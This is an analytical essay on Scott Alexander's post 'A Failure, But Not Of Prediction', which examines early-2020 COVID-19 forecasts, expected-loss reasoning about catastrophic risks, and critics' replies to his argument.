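# Scott Alexander's "A Failure, But Not Of Prediction" and acting on catastrophic probabilities

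## What was forecast about COVID-19 in early 2020

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. He published *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* there on 14 April 2020, about a month after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 a pandemic. He argued that even the best forecasters could hardly have foreseen the scale of the pandemic in February, but that journalists and health authorities had failed to act on a moderate chance of catastrophe. Alexander and others later applied the argument to the risks of artificial intelligence.

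Between January and March 2020, several groups made dated numerical forecasts of the epidemic. Comparing these forecasts with what happened gives a partial measure of how well people foresaw the pandemic.

### Some vocabulary

A probability forecast gives the percentage chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as "a 30% chance that the WHO declares a pandemic by 31 March". On 1 April, everybody can agree on whether that happened. "This could get serious" is not a probability forecast, because it gives no percentage, defined event or date.

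One such forecast is nearly impossible to grade. Someone who gives rain a 10% chance may have judged the weather well even if it rains. Over many forecasts, though, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated chances match the outcomes. Alexander grades himself this way. His list in *2020 Predictions*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a 90% chance of fewer than 3 million US coronavirus deaths. If he is well calibrated, about nine in ten of his 90% predictions come true.

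In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts four questions about the pandemic's toll that year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). For each question, the experts gave a range that they were 75% sure would contain the answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain about three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, and those given by members of the public contained about 0.5. Both groups made their ranges too narrow, which psychologists call overconfidence.

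A superforecaster is a person selected for accuracy in forecasting tournaments run by Philip Tetlock, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers for a contest run by a US intelligence research agency. Each year they put the top 2% on teams together, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The contest used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. A forecast of 3% for an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.03)² + (0 − 0.97)², or about 1.88, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

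Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In an essay prompted partly by Alexander's post, the science writer Tom Chivers (2020) says that a 10% chance of ten deaths is as worrying as one certain death. Likewise, a 3% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 30,000 lives, so a risk can be very bad even when its forecast probability is low.

### The 3% question

Alexander's main evidence that forecasting is difficult is a single number from Tetlock's superforecasters, who were estimating how many coronavirus cases the WHO would have reported by 20 March 2020. The public version of the question, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), opened on 28 January, when the WHO's count was 2,798. Forecasters divided their probability among five ranges, from "less than 10,000" to "more than 200,000".

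On 20 February the superforecasters gave the highest range, above 200,000 cases, a 3% chance. Two weeks later they saw no reason to change their minds, according to *New blog*, a notice from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk. By then their confidence in the range from 100,000 to 200,000 had risen as high as 96%. On 13 March, two days after the WHO declared a pandemic, Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) put that range at 86% and the highest range at 13%. The WHO had reported 125,288 cases as of 12 March, about 7,000 more than the day before. Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, estimated that this pace would lead to about 190,000 by the deadline, and warned that further spread and wider testing could easily push the count past 200,000. The question closed in the highest range on 19 March, after a week in which the WHO's count grew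 by more than 10,000 a day.

Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 3% chance happen about three times in a hundred, so one outcome doesn't show that the February forecast was wrong. The March forecast looks worse. The daily increase had just risen from about 5,000 to about 7,000, and with a week left the superforecasters still gave roughly a one-in-eight chance of crossing the threshold. They seem to have assumed linear growth in an epidemic that was growing exponentially.

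Alexander describes the forecast as a 3% chance of "200,000+ coronavirus cases", but the question also had the limitation that it used the WHO's count, which included only cases that health systems had found. In *Coronalinks 3/19/20* (2020), posted on Slate Star Codex the day the question closed, Alexander collected estimates that real infections were perhaps 5 to 20 times the official figures, with the ratio varying by country. At those ratios, 200,000 reported cases would mean between one and four million infections. The definition of a case also changed while the question was open. From 17 February, Good Judgment Open counted patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test, because the WHO had started to include them.

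The deadline matters even more. If the count on 20 March had been 190,000, as the straight line implied, the superforecasters would have scored very well and the pandemic would have been just as deadly. A forecaster could have given 3% to 200,000 reported cases within a month and 30% to millions of deaths within two years without contradiction. The 3% was a forecast about the speed of spread and testing over four weeks, not the probability of a catastrophe, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by the eventual death toll to get the expected loss as of February.

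### Forecasts of spread, deaths and the economy

Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from anyone who registers them, came nearer to estimating the probability of catastrophe. *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, by its founders Anthony Aguirre and Gregory Laughlin with Gaia Dempsey, reports that the site took in more than 18,000 predictions about the disease from late January on. On 27 February its pooled forecast put the chance of spread to billions of people at 19%, according to a comment that its author later quoted in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* ("X-risks" are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential). The commenter thought such spread would probably kill tens of millions. The figure is second-hand, and the comment leaves out the question's exact wording and deadline. Still, it shows that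 a public forecasting site gave a chance of almost one in five to a much worse outcome than the one superforecasters had put at 3% a week earlier.

Some forecasts were also too high. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* reports that on 1 March Wei Dai, a contributor to the rationalist forum LessWrong, expected half the world to catch the virus and between 190 and 760 million people to die.

Some question writers did not anticipate how many people would die that spring. On 21 February, when the WHO had recorded 2,009 deaths, Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19) will the World* (2020) asked forecasters to predict the death toll as of 1 June. The top range was "more than 5,500". The WHO's count passed 5,500 on 15 March, eleven weeks before that date.

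Few epidemiologists published numerical forecasts in these months. Most of those who did were answering a weekly survey by Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich at the University of Massachusetts. In the first round, on 17 February, they asked whether the US case count would exceed 100 by 1 April, according to McAndrew's *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*. On 16 and 17 March, they asked eighteen experts to predict the number of confirmed US cases on 29 March. Chivers reports that the average prediction was 20,000 and the actual number was 122,653. Only three of the eighteen gave a worst case that high. Recchia and colleagues give the experts' pooled 80% range as 10,500 to 81,500, and use a different tally for the outcome, 139,061.

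Part of this error came from increased testing. US testing grew from 10,000 or 15,000 a day to about 100,000 a day between the survey and the target date, as the commentary site Hot Air (2020) pointed out, so the case count would have jumped even if infections had not increased. When the experts were asked again a week later, they forecast 117,000 cases.

The eighteen experts, whose forecast for the next twelve days was wrong by a factor of six, did far better when forecasting deaths in the same March survey. McAndrew and Reich (2022) report in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* that the pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 US deaths by the end of 2020 and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The country had recorded fewer than 100 deaths at that point, and the year-end count was 336,802. But by mid-March, the weeks that Alexander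 cares about had already passed.

Economic forecasts also changed slowly. Good Judgment's *Will coronavirus cause a US recession in 2020* put the superforecasters' probability of a US recession that year at 18% in January and 36% in March. On 6 March, in another of Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), they still gave a 51% chance that euro area output would not shrink in any quarter through the end of the year. The recessions that followed were the worst in decades.

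Alexander also cites the stock market, which he says reached its all-time high on 12 February. US share indexes did set records that day. Culp (2020), in *Wall Street sets record closing highs as coronavirus fears subside*, attributed the rally to news that China had reported its fewest new cases in two weeks. The S&P 500, the broadest of the main indexes, peaked a week later, on 19 February, at 3,386.15, according to Choe, Veiga and Troise (2020) in *S&P 500 hits a new record, erasing last of pandemic losses*. Alexander also writes that prices did not really plummet until mid-March, which is too late. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2020) recorded a 10% fall within six trading days of the peak, or by 27 February.

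Investors were calm until 19 February and badly frightened about a week later. But a share index is hard to read as a forecast, because it isn't tied to a defined event or date, and it combines the chance of a pandemic with guesses about profits and government rescue money. For example, the S&P 500 closed above its February record on 18 August 2020, when the pandemic was still spreading.

### Headlines and warnings

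Alexander opens his post with headlines that had aged badly, most of them from a list by Real Clear Politics. Vox tweeted that this would not be a deadly pandemic. The Daily Beast called flu the real threat, and the New York Times ran a piece called "The pandemic panic". Chivers adds one of his own headlines from January, "China's coronavirus will not be the next Black Death", and admits that he was claiming almost nothing, since a disease can be much less severe than the Black Death and still be a calamity.

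Real Clear Politics picked those headlines because they were embarrassing, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary reader saw. Many alarming reports were published at the same time. On 25 January, epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that each infected person was passing the virus to 2.6 others, according to the timeline in *Experts shmexperts* (2020), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory. Before the end of the month, some specialists were warning that containment might no longer be feasible, as Scientific American's *Experts Warn of Possible Sustained Global Spread of New Coronavirus* reported. On 2 February, the New York Times ran McNeil (2020), *Wuhan coronavirus looks increasingly like a pandemic, experts say*, which reported that many of the world's leading infectious disease experts thought the virus was "now likely to become a pandemic that circles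 the globe".

That was correct, more than five weeks before the WHO used the word "pandemic". But it was a forecast of the virus's spread and left open how much harm it would do. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, distinguished the two in a remark that KFF Health News' *As Coronavirus Cases Rise In China* (2020) reprinted on 3 February. He said the virus was almost certainly going to cause a pandemic. "But will it be catastrophic? I don't know." In the same digest, Mike Ryan, who ran the WHO's emergencies programme, said containment was still worth trying. A month later, The Washington Post's *How bad will the coronavirus outbreak get in the U.S* (2020) reported that experts thought the outbreak might be on the scale of the 1957 influenza pandemic and that a repeat of 1918 was unlikely.

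The clearest official warning in the United States came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at a briefing on 25 February, though the agency's transcript is dated the 26th. Santhanam (2020) covered the briefing for PBS that day in *Virus spread in U.S. is not a question of 'if but when,'*. Nancy Messonnier, who directed the CDC's centre for respiratory diseases, told reporters that she expected the virus to spread within the country and that "disruption to everyday life may be severe". She had called her local school superintendent that morning to ask about plans for closures. The CDC (2020) transcript lists 14 confirmed US cases, not counting people the government had flown home.

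A reporter asked Messonnier whether the agency now saw an extremely strong chance of a serious outbreak. She gave no percentage. She said spread in the United States might be "reasonably mild" or "very severe", and nobody yet knew which. The CDC hoped it would not be severe, she added, but had for many weeks been planning "as if it is".

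## The argument of the post, step by step

Alexander defends the approach Messonnier described, which was to prepare for a severe outbreak without knowing how likely it was.

### Why prediction was hard

Alexander's Slate Star Codex post starts with two political upsets. The election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning the presidency just before he won it, and Tetlock's superforecasters gave Brexit a 23% chance just before British voters chose it. Alexander thinks both forecasts were close to the best anyone could have made, because small random events can have large effects. He then points out that the superforecasters gave a 3% chance of 200,000 reported coronavirus cases within a month, and that share prices reached a record high on 12 February. He concludes that predicting the scale of the pandemic in mid-February was really hard.

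Most people would prepare for a 29% or 23% chance of something terrible, but whether to prepare for a 3% chance depends much more on how burdensome the preparation is.

Alexander also asks why he didn't announce the pandemic himself if it was so easy to foresee. He had begun stocking up half-heartedly in mid-February, and in early March he told his readers to prepare. He gives himself a B-minus for this. His advice, in Slate Star Codex's *Coronavirus* (2020), was modest. He called his confidence "very weak", linked to a guide by the journalist Kelsey Piper, and said that food seemed to matter most. He thought readers probably didn't need to store water or buy a generator, since Wuhan still had running water and electricity.

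### The cryonics survey

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people's bodies or brains after death in the hope that a future civilisation can revive them. Alexander used to survey users of LessWrong, a surprising number of whom had signed up for it. On average, frequent users gave cryonics a 12% chance of working and a control group gave it 15%, so the group that included the people who had signed up was, if anything, more sceptical.

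Alexander attributes this to how the two groups used their numbers. The control group saw that 15% was less than half, concluded that cryonics probably wouldn't work, and stopped there. The frequent users thought a 12% chance of eternal life was worth the price of a freezer.

But the individual answers don't fit this story very well. *LessWrong and cryonics*, an analysis on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reports that the control group consisted of newcomers to the same forum, and that about a sixth of the veterans had signed up in 2012. The 12% therefore combines the estimates of veterans who had signed up with those of the many more who had not. When Mitchell Porter, a forum member, separated the two groups in the next year's data, the veterans who had signed up gave an average of 26% and the others gave 12%. Alexander writes that the customers had no more faith in cryonics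 than everyone else, but in Porter's figures they were about twice as optimistic as the other veterans.

Gwern also pooled five surveys taken between 2009 and 2014. How close people were to signing up for cryonics correlated more strongly with their estimates of its success (0.27) than with their karma (0.06), a points score that rises with well-received posts and serves here as a measure of experience on the forum.

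Part of Alexander's point still holds. An average of 26% is well below half, so many of the people who signed up were paying for something they expected to fail, which can be sensible. The newcomers in the 2013 survey gave an average of 21%, and none of them had signed up, which also fits his account. But the veterans may have differed from the newcomers in other ways, and Gwern suggests that more of them were committed transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as death. The survey is therefore only weak evidence that the veterans had learned to reason better about probabilities.

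### Masks and parachutes

Alexander illustrates the two ways of using a number with Goofus and Gallant, the badly behaved and well-behaved boys in an American children's magazine. Goofus treats a new idea as false until someone proves it, while Gallant estimates the chance that it is true and weighs the benefits of acting against the drawbacks.

Alexander's main example is face masks. A few weeks earlier he had reviewed the research and concluded that masks probably reduced the spread of disease, and he wondered why the CDC had told the public not to wear them. He suspected the CDC was lying to save masks for hospital staff. But it had been giving the same advice for a decade, so he looked for the cause in medicine's standard of proof.

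Alexander then turns to a mock review that Smith and Pell published in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003, which reported finding no randomised controlled trials of parachutes. Such a trial assigns people by chance to receive a treatment or go without it, and compares the results. Smith and Pell suggested that anyone who accepts no other evidence should volunteer for a placebo-controlled parachute trial with a crossover design, in which every volunteer eventually gets the placebo.

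Alexander has some sympathy with the doctors. The parody itself includes one reason for their caution: observational studies had suggested that hormone replacement therapy was good for women's hearts, until trials showed that it raised the risk of heart disease. Quacks can also produce a common-sense explanation for almost anything. But he objects that doctors treated "not proven to work" as "doesn't work", even in an emergency, when nobody could ethically run the missing trials.

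Alexander says Gallant would have put the chance that masks work at perhaps 80% and weighed it against the inconvenience of wearing a silly piece of cloth. Alexander describes this as an 80% chance of stopping a deadly pandemic, which is too generous, because masks can reduce transmission without coming close to stopping a pandemic. The downside in February was also greater than some discomfort. In Scientific American's *Preparing for Coronavirus to Strike the U.S*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned that many places had already run out of masks and that health workers needed them most. Homemade cloth masks would avoid the shortage, but they would help only if they also reduce transmission.

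### The question for journalists

Journalists defended their coverage by saying they had passed on what the WHO, the CDC and leading epidemiologists were telling them. Alexander accepts this, and he doesn't want reporters to overrule specialists. Alexander, a psychiatrist, thinks the journalist Johann Hari overruled psychiatric experts, with terrible results. He wants reporters to also ask experts how confident they are, as a percentage.

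An expert who calls a disaster unlikely might mean a 29%, 10% or 1% chance. Alexander doubts that anyone could have defended a figure below 10% once Wuhan was under lockdown. A reporter who heard "10%" rather than "unlikely" had a very different story to write. Alexander writes its headline in capitals, giving a ten percent chance of a pandemic that wrecks the global economy, kills hundreds of thousands of people and keeps readers at home for months.

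Asking doesn't guarantee an answer. On 25 February, a reporter pressed Messonnier with a question very close to Alexander's, but she didn't give a number.

Alexander thinks people waited for proof instead. He remembers hearing that there was no reason to panic because the United States had only ten cases, which he compares to staying calm about an asteroid because it is still several weeks away. Gallant would have checked prediction markets and asked leading experts for probabilities. If he had heard 10% or 20%, he would have weighed the benefits and drawbacks of quarantine and social distancing and decided in favour of them.

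### The rule behind the argument

Alexander never writes out Gallant's calculation. It needs four quantities: *p*, the chance of catastrophe; *L*, the loss if it happens; *r*, the share of that loss that a precaution would avert; and *C*, the cost of the precaution. Acting pays on average when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the break-even probability, *C*/(*rL*). The precaution is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is higher than this.

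In an invented example, a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, and precautions costing $100 billion would avert 20% of that, or $2 trillion. The break-even probability is $100 billion divided by $2 trillion, or 5%. If the chance of the pandemic is 10%, the precautions save $200 billion in expectation, which is twice what they cost. If the chance is 3%, they save only $60 billion, which is less than they cost, so the government should not pay for them.

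A government that follows this rule will usually look foolish. If it acts on a hundred separate threats that each have a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe, about ninety of its alarms will be false. It will spend $10 trillion and avert $2 trillion in losses from each of about ten catastrophes, for a total of $20 trillion. That is an excellent return, but it may take a long time to show. The chance that the first ten alarms are all false is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

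The human body seems to work similarly. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) explains why pain, vomiting and anxiety so often turn out to be unnecessary. When responding does little harm, missing a danger could be disastrous, and the signs are unclear, the best possible alarm system produces many false alarms. He adds that better information could reduce the number of false alarms without any loss of safety.

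Separating *p* from *r* also shows how Alexander's examples differ. In February the doubt was mainly about *p*, but with masks it was about *r*, since by April the pandemic was no longer in doubt. Alexander blurs the two when he justifies tough measures by their 10 or 20 percent chance "of averting catastrophe". That is the chance of the catastrophe itself, so he has assumed that the measures would avert all of it. If they avert a fifth of the loss, a 10% chance of catastrophe makes them only as valuable as a 2% chance of averting the whole loss.

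### The missing numbers

The only coronavirus forecast Alexander cites is the 3%, but Gallant acts on 10 or 20%. Alexander doesn't derive the higher figure. He points to how bad things already looked in Wuhan, and remarks that if people give frozen brains a 12 to 15% chance of revival, the coronavirus surely deserved more. The 3% was only about reported cases within a month. A reader who takes it as the experts' estimate of disaster will find that nobody gave Gallant the number he acts on.

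Better numbers were available by 25 February, when Spencer Greenberg, who founded the website Clearer Thinking, recorded Metaculus users' predictions of deaths by the end of 2020. *Coronavirus* (Greenberg, 2020) lists a 50% chance of at least 52,000 deaths worldwide, a 25% chance of at least 772,000 and a 3% chance of at least 100 million. So, according to a public forecast, there was a one in four chance of a death toll at least as bad as the one in Alexander's headline.

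These forecasts also support Alexander's case against Goofus better than the cryonics survey does. Someone using the middle estimate would have planned for 52,000 deaths. But the expected number of deaths was at least 3.2 million, counting each range at its lowest value, and 3 million of those came from the 3% chance of the worst outcome. Greenberg told his American readers to worry less about the average course of the disease than about scenarios that were at most 10% likely.

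The calculation is fragile, though. It is very hard to check whether a forecaster's 3% chance of 100 million deaths should have been 0.3%, and that change alone would lower the minimum expected toll to about half a million. Greenberg himself cautioned that nobody knew whether the Metaculus forecasters were accurate.

Alexander also leaves out the cost of quarantine and social distancing. If the precautions in the invented example cost $500 billion instead of $100 billion, the break-even probability rises to 25%, and neither a 10% nor a 20% chance is enough to justify them. He may well be right that distancing was worth it, but he asserts this without doing a cost-benefit analysis.

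### The people he praises

The post ends by praising eight people who "got things exactly right", a list Alexander takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They include Bill Gates, the investor Balaji Srinivasan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong. Alexander counts only one of the eight as an expert in the field. He says they reacted better than the experts did to the same probability of disaster. He doesn't think they were better at epidemiology, or that they necessarily considered a disaster more likely.

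He gives no evidence for this. Aaronson, in *On “armchair epidemiology”*, names the eight in an email he wishes he had sent to a friend in early February, without attributing a probability to any of them. The eight may simply have thought a disaster more likely. Wei Dai, who wrote on the same forum as several of Alexander's friends, expected half the world to catch the virus, which the superforecasters certainly did not. One of Aaronson's commenters, David Karger, also pointed out that some people will always turn out to have guessed right, so one has to count the similar people who guessed wrong as well.

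Aaronson's own story is better evidence for Alexander than the list is, because Aaronson had a reasonable forecast and failed to use it. By mid-to-late February he accepted that millions of people might die, and said so on Facebook, but he took a few more weeks to act as if he believed it. Another commenter described a similar failure. In March they worked out that 3 million people would die if everyone in the country caught the virus and 1% died, but that sounded crazy, so they publicly predicted 30,000.

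Alexander calls Tufekci "an even clearer example". In 2014 she had warned about another epidemic, and her argument in *Ebola* resembled what everyone was saying in 2020: global institutions were failing and nobody understood exponential growth. She quoted a CDC estimate that there could be a million cases by the end of the year, but there were only about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this as a failed prediction. He says her point, as with the coronavirus, was that the epidemic might be very bad and that people needed to prepare. In his view, scoring her as right half the time would be "the wrong framework".

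Alexander is right about the score, and he could have made the point more strongly. In its *Questions and Answers* about the estimate, CDC projected 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The projection assumed no stepped-up response and no change in communities' behaviour, so a lower count after the response grew doesn't make it wrong. The agency called its estimates "a warning and a call to action" and said the epidemic could be stopped by getting about 70% of patients into treatment units or similarly safe settings.

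But neither of Tufekci's warnings is about a moderate probability. The blogger digby's *Yes, we should panic* reprints long passages of the 2014 article, in which Tufekci agrees that Americans and Europeans need not panic about Ebola at home, where she thought the chances were "infinitesimal". She was alarmed about West Africa, where the epidemic was already raging and where containing it was "a no-brainer, and not that expensive". In the rule's terms, *p* and *r* were high and *C* was low, so almost anyone who did the arithmetic would favour acting.

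She wrote in 2020, after the CDC had announced that it expected the virus to spread in the United States. She called its global spread "almost inevitable" but was less sure how much harm it would do, since that depended on how people responded. She asked households to take the inexpensive step of storing enough ordinary food to stay at home for two or three weeks.

Piper's coverage for Vox fits Alexander's argument much better. On 6 February she wrote that the coronavirus had killed fewer people than flu in January but might kill more in February. Hospitals in Wuhan could test only the most severe cases, and nobody knew whether other countries would catch their own cases in time. She thought deaths could climb into the tens of thousands if they didn't. She concluded that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic, but that scenario is still in play". She then wrote an article urging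 people to buy essential food and supplies.

Alexander marks her prediction as wrong and her advice as exactly right. She is the only person the post shows thinking a disaster unlikely and recommending preparation anyway. But she gave no percentage, so even in her case nobody can check whether her estimate matched the experts'. Alexander discloses that he met her through LessWrong and says he doesn't think this is a coincidence.

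### Whether forecasts matter

Alexander's boldest conclusion, which he draws from Piper's example, is that getting predictions exactly right "becomes almost superfluous" for someone who is good enough at handling uncertainty.

Tinned beans cost little, and as Tufekci pointed out, a household can still eat them if no disaster comes. *C* is therefore close to zero, and so is the break-even probability, which means that a 3% chance of disaster justifies buying food just as a 30% chance does.

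Alexander extends the point to much more expensive measures. "Uncertainty about the world doesn't imply uncertainty about the best course of action", he writes, and he says a good article in February would have told readers that they should definitely stop large gatherings. This reasoning works when every plausible value of *p* is on the same side of the break-even probability. In the invented example, where break-even is 5%, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe between 6% and 60% can act without narrowing it down, but someone who puts it between 3% and 10% needs a better forecast, because the precautions lose $40 billion on average at 3% and gain $100 billion at 10%.

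We can estimate what a better forecast is worth. Suppose that half of the threats that look like 10% risks actually have a 3% chance of becoming catastrophes, and the other half have a 17% chance. A government that can't tell them apart should act on all of them, for an average gain of $100 billion per threat. With a forecaster who can tell them apart, it would act only on the 17% threats and gain $240 billion on each, or an average of $120 billion across all the threats. The forecaster is therefore worth $20 billion per threat to a government that already reasons like Gallant.

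## Replies to the argument about COVID-19

### Was the pandemic so hard to predict?

Mitch Lindgren, the first commenter on the Slate Star Codex post, objected to how it treats the forecasts of Trump's victory and Brexit. Alexander says he isn't criticising Silver or Tetlock, but Lindgren thought his wording still implied they were wrong, and asked what they should have predicted instead. The same question applies to the coronavirus. If a better method would have given a more accurate forecast than the superforecasters' 3%, their number doesn't show that the pandemic was hard to predict.

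The Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid* treats the 3% as a lesson in overconfidence, and calls it about as low as anyone would go without claiming certainty. That overstates things, since a forecast of 0.1% would be thirty times lower and still not claim certainty. A plausible reason the 3% was too low is that superforecasters usually start from the "outside view", meaning how often similar things have happened before. Most new outbreaks die out, so this gives a low starting number. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) warns that the outside view neglects systemic risks. The alternative is an "inside view", which works from the details of the case. In *Lessons from covid predictions: always use multiple models*, a forecaster who had misjudged whether the virus would spread globally regrets relying on a single model, and thinks an estimate based on infection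 rates and the likely effect of preventive measures would have helped.

Tufekci's own account also conflicts with Alexander's. He writes that she can't pick out the bad epidemics "any better than anyone else". But in *Lessons from a pandemic anniversary*, published in her newsletter, she describes specific evidence that changed her mind. China was taking very costly action, which she thinks one should always pay attention to. Then she read a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and became convinced that only very quick and dramatic action could still prevent a pandemic. So she seems to have thought a pandemic was more probable than most people did, and to have been more willing to act on that probability.

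Some specialists also gave a huge outbreak a high probability. Kevin Zhou, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, said plenty of experts had predicted one in January, and that he had begun preparing after reading their reports. Aaronson agreed that many medical experts had been right very early, and named Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration. He added that almost none of them held power at the WHO or the CDC.

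If prediction was easier than Alexander says, the case for acting in February is stronger, because *p* was higher. But his explanation of why some people did better is weaker.

The journalist Tim Harford looks at preparation in the years before the pandemic. "We were warned, both by the experts and by reality," Harford (2020) writes in *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*. He understands why countries don't keep spare doctors, who are expensive, but finds it harder to explain why they had so few masks, or why interest in coronavirus vaccines faded after 2004, the year after the SARS epidemic. A good forecast in February 2020 would have come too late for a vaccine programme that needed years. Harford's own experience fits Alexander's account well, because he interviewed an epidemiologist about the virus in mid-February but says he was slow to grasp what was happening.

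### Why people kept quiet

Alexander blames the silence on bad reasoning. Tom Chivers, writing eight days after the post, largely agrees but thinks incentives mattered more. Politicians and journalists have bosses to please and reputations to protect. Chivers points out that if they warn about 10% risks and have the odds right, nothing will happen nine times out of ten and they will look stupid, so it is safer for them to say what everybody else is saying.

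Suppose a journalist loses *F* in reputation for a false alarm and gains *G* for a warning that comes true, where *G* includes avoiding the blame for staying silent. If the probability of disaster is *p*, warning benefits the journalist only when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. At a 10% chance, *G* has to be more than nine times *F*. It probably isn't, because when every newspaper misses a disaster, no single reporter gets much of the blame. Even a journalist who understands probability may therefore keep quiet.

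People who were there describe this pressure. One of Aaronson's commenters recalled suggesting at a faculty lunch in mid-February that a large physics meeting be cancelled. Several colleagues laughed, and the head of department accused the commenter of "fear-mongering". The infectious disease specialist Céline Gounder told KFF Health News after the 2020 US election that experts had hesitated to say that this was the big pandemic they had long expected "for fear of seeming alarmist".

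In the same article, the epidemiologist Mark Wilson warned that people stop listening to anyone who cries wolf too often. This harms the public as well as the person who warns, and Alexander leaves it out of his argument. In the invented example from the previous section, the break-even probability doubles from 5% to 10% if earlier false alarms have made people so weary that the precautions avert only 10% of the loss instead of 20%. A government that expects this should save some of its warnings for the larger threats.

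Chivers is hard on his own coverage, asking why he wasn't telling people to stock up on protective equipment in January if he thought there was a real chance of disaster. He proposes making predictions that can turn out false and keeping score, and he ends with three predictions, each at 65% confidence. One was that the UK would have fewer than 50,000 confirmed COVID-19 deaths by 1 April 2021, but the count was more than twice that.

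Piper also had second thoughts about her work. In March 2020, a month before Alexander held up her coverage as a shining example, she posted a "mea culpa" thread on Twitter. She discusses what she got wrong in *How to reason about COVID* (2021), an episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking, whose notes list the thread.

Bad incentives and bad reasoning need different remedies. Asking experts for a percentage helps if they have never thought about one. If they have a number but fear the consequences of saying it, their employers and readers have to stop punishing false alarms, which is much harder to achieve. Stating the number may still protect experts a little, since "10%" is easier to defend afterwards than "prepare for a pandemic".

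### Were the rationalists early?

Alexander suggests that practice in probabilistic reasoning, of the kind LessWrong encourages, helped people respond well to COVID-19. If so, LessWrong users should have acted sooner than others who had the same information. The dates of their public posts are little evidence that they did.

LessWrong had almost nothing on the virus before 5 February, and its posts didn't express serious worry until the second half of the month. Its most prominent call to prepare appeared on 28 February. By then the CDC had warned Americans of severe disruption, San Francisco had declared a state of emergency, and Canada's health minister had advised people to store food and medicine. About a month earlier, in a Morning Consult poll of 24 to 26 January, 37% of Americans had already said they were very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. Alexander's own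 advice to his readers came in early March.

Defenders of the community reply that forum posts are a poor record of what people did. Some rationalists in Silicon Valley reportedly began stocking up and cancelling large gatherings in early February, and some chose whom they wanted to be locked down with before any American lockdown. Effective altruists, whose movement overlaps with LessWrong, were writing about the outbreak by 26 January. These examples are evidence, but people are more likely to remember friends who prepared than friends who didn't, and nobody has compared the rationalists with a similar group of educated people who had never heard of LessWrong.

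Another reply concerns Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, who has credited the rationalists with convincing him that Britain's coronavirus policy had to change. This shows that they had influence, which may have mattered a great deal, but not that they were early. Cummings read rationalist blogs and may have paid less attention to others giving the same warnings. It is also unclear which decision he means. On 14 March, more than two weeks after the blog posts, 229 scientists were still publicly urging the government to take tougher measures. The government advised people to avoid non-essential contact on 16 March and announced a lockdown on the 23rd.

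The later British response may explain some of the disagreement. Chivers, who writes from Britain, remembers Slate Star Codex and another rationalist blog accepting stockpiling and masks "weeks before the rest of us". A blog post from the end of February was weeks ahead of British policy but slightly behind the CDC.

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background, was active in effective altruism. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2020, he said he thought many effective altruists had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most non-experts. But he complained that some made confident recommendations without reading the research, for instance on cloth masks, where a trial among health workers had given worrying results. He also thought the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of the effective altruists in what they were considering.

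All this weakens Alexander's claim about people, which already rested on a doubtful cryonics survey and a list drawn up afterwards. Most of the eight people on that list aren't known mainly as LessWrong users, so the forum's dates don't show whether they were early. The dates also don't affect the decision rule, because whether a precaution was worth taking on 25 February didn't depend on whether a blogger or the CDC recommended it.

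### Radical uncertainty

Some critics reject the probability itself. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, in Prospect's *The radical uncertainties of coronavirus* (2020), distinguish puzzles from mysteries. Superforecasters are good at puzzles, which are well-defined questions with objectively correct answers, such as whether the UK will have more than 100,000 confirmed cases by 15 May. "How serious will the outbreak be?" is a mystery, whose answer may be unclear even after the outbreak ends. Kay and King use the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which we know something, but not enough to act with confidence.

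Kay and King think probabilities work where the underlying process stays much the same, as with ordinary mortality or car accidents. A pandemic changes how people behave, which in turn changes its course. They accept that a pandemic was likely at some point, but say there is no sensible probability to give for a coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019. They recommend building resilience instead of forecasting, by organising systems so that the failure of one part doesn't bring down the rest.

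Kay and King are right that the 3% question was a puzzle, which people later mistook for a forecast of disaster. But forecasters can turn parts of a mystery into puzzles. The number of deaths by the end of the year doesn't capture everything that "serious" means, but a government could have learned a good deal from it in February. Kay and King also make predictions, saying that serious pandemics are likely to be self-limiting and describing COVID-19 as "a brief if nasty disease". These predictions are harder to check because they don't include percentages.

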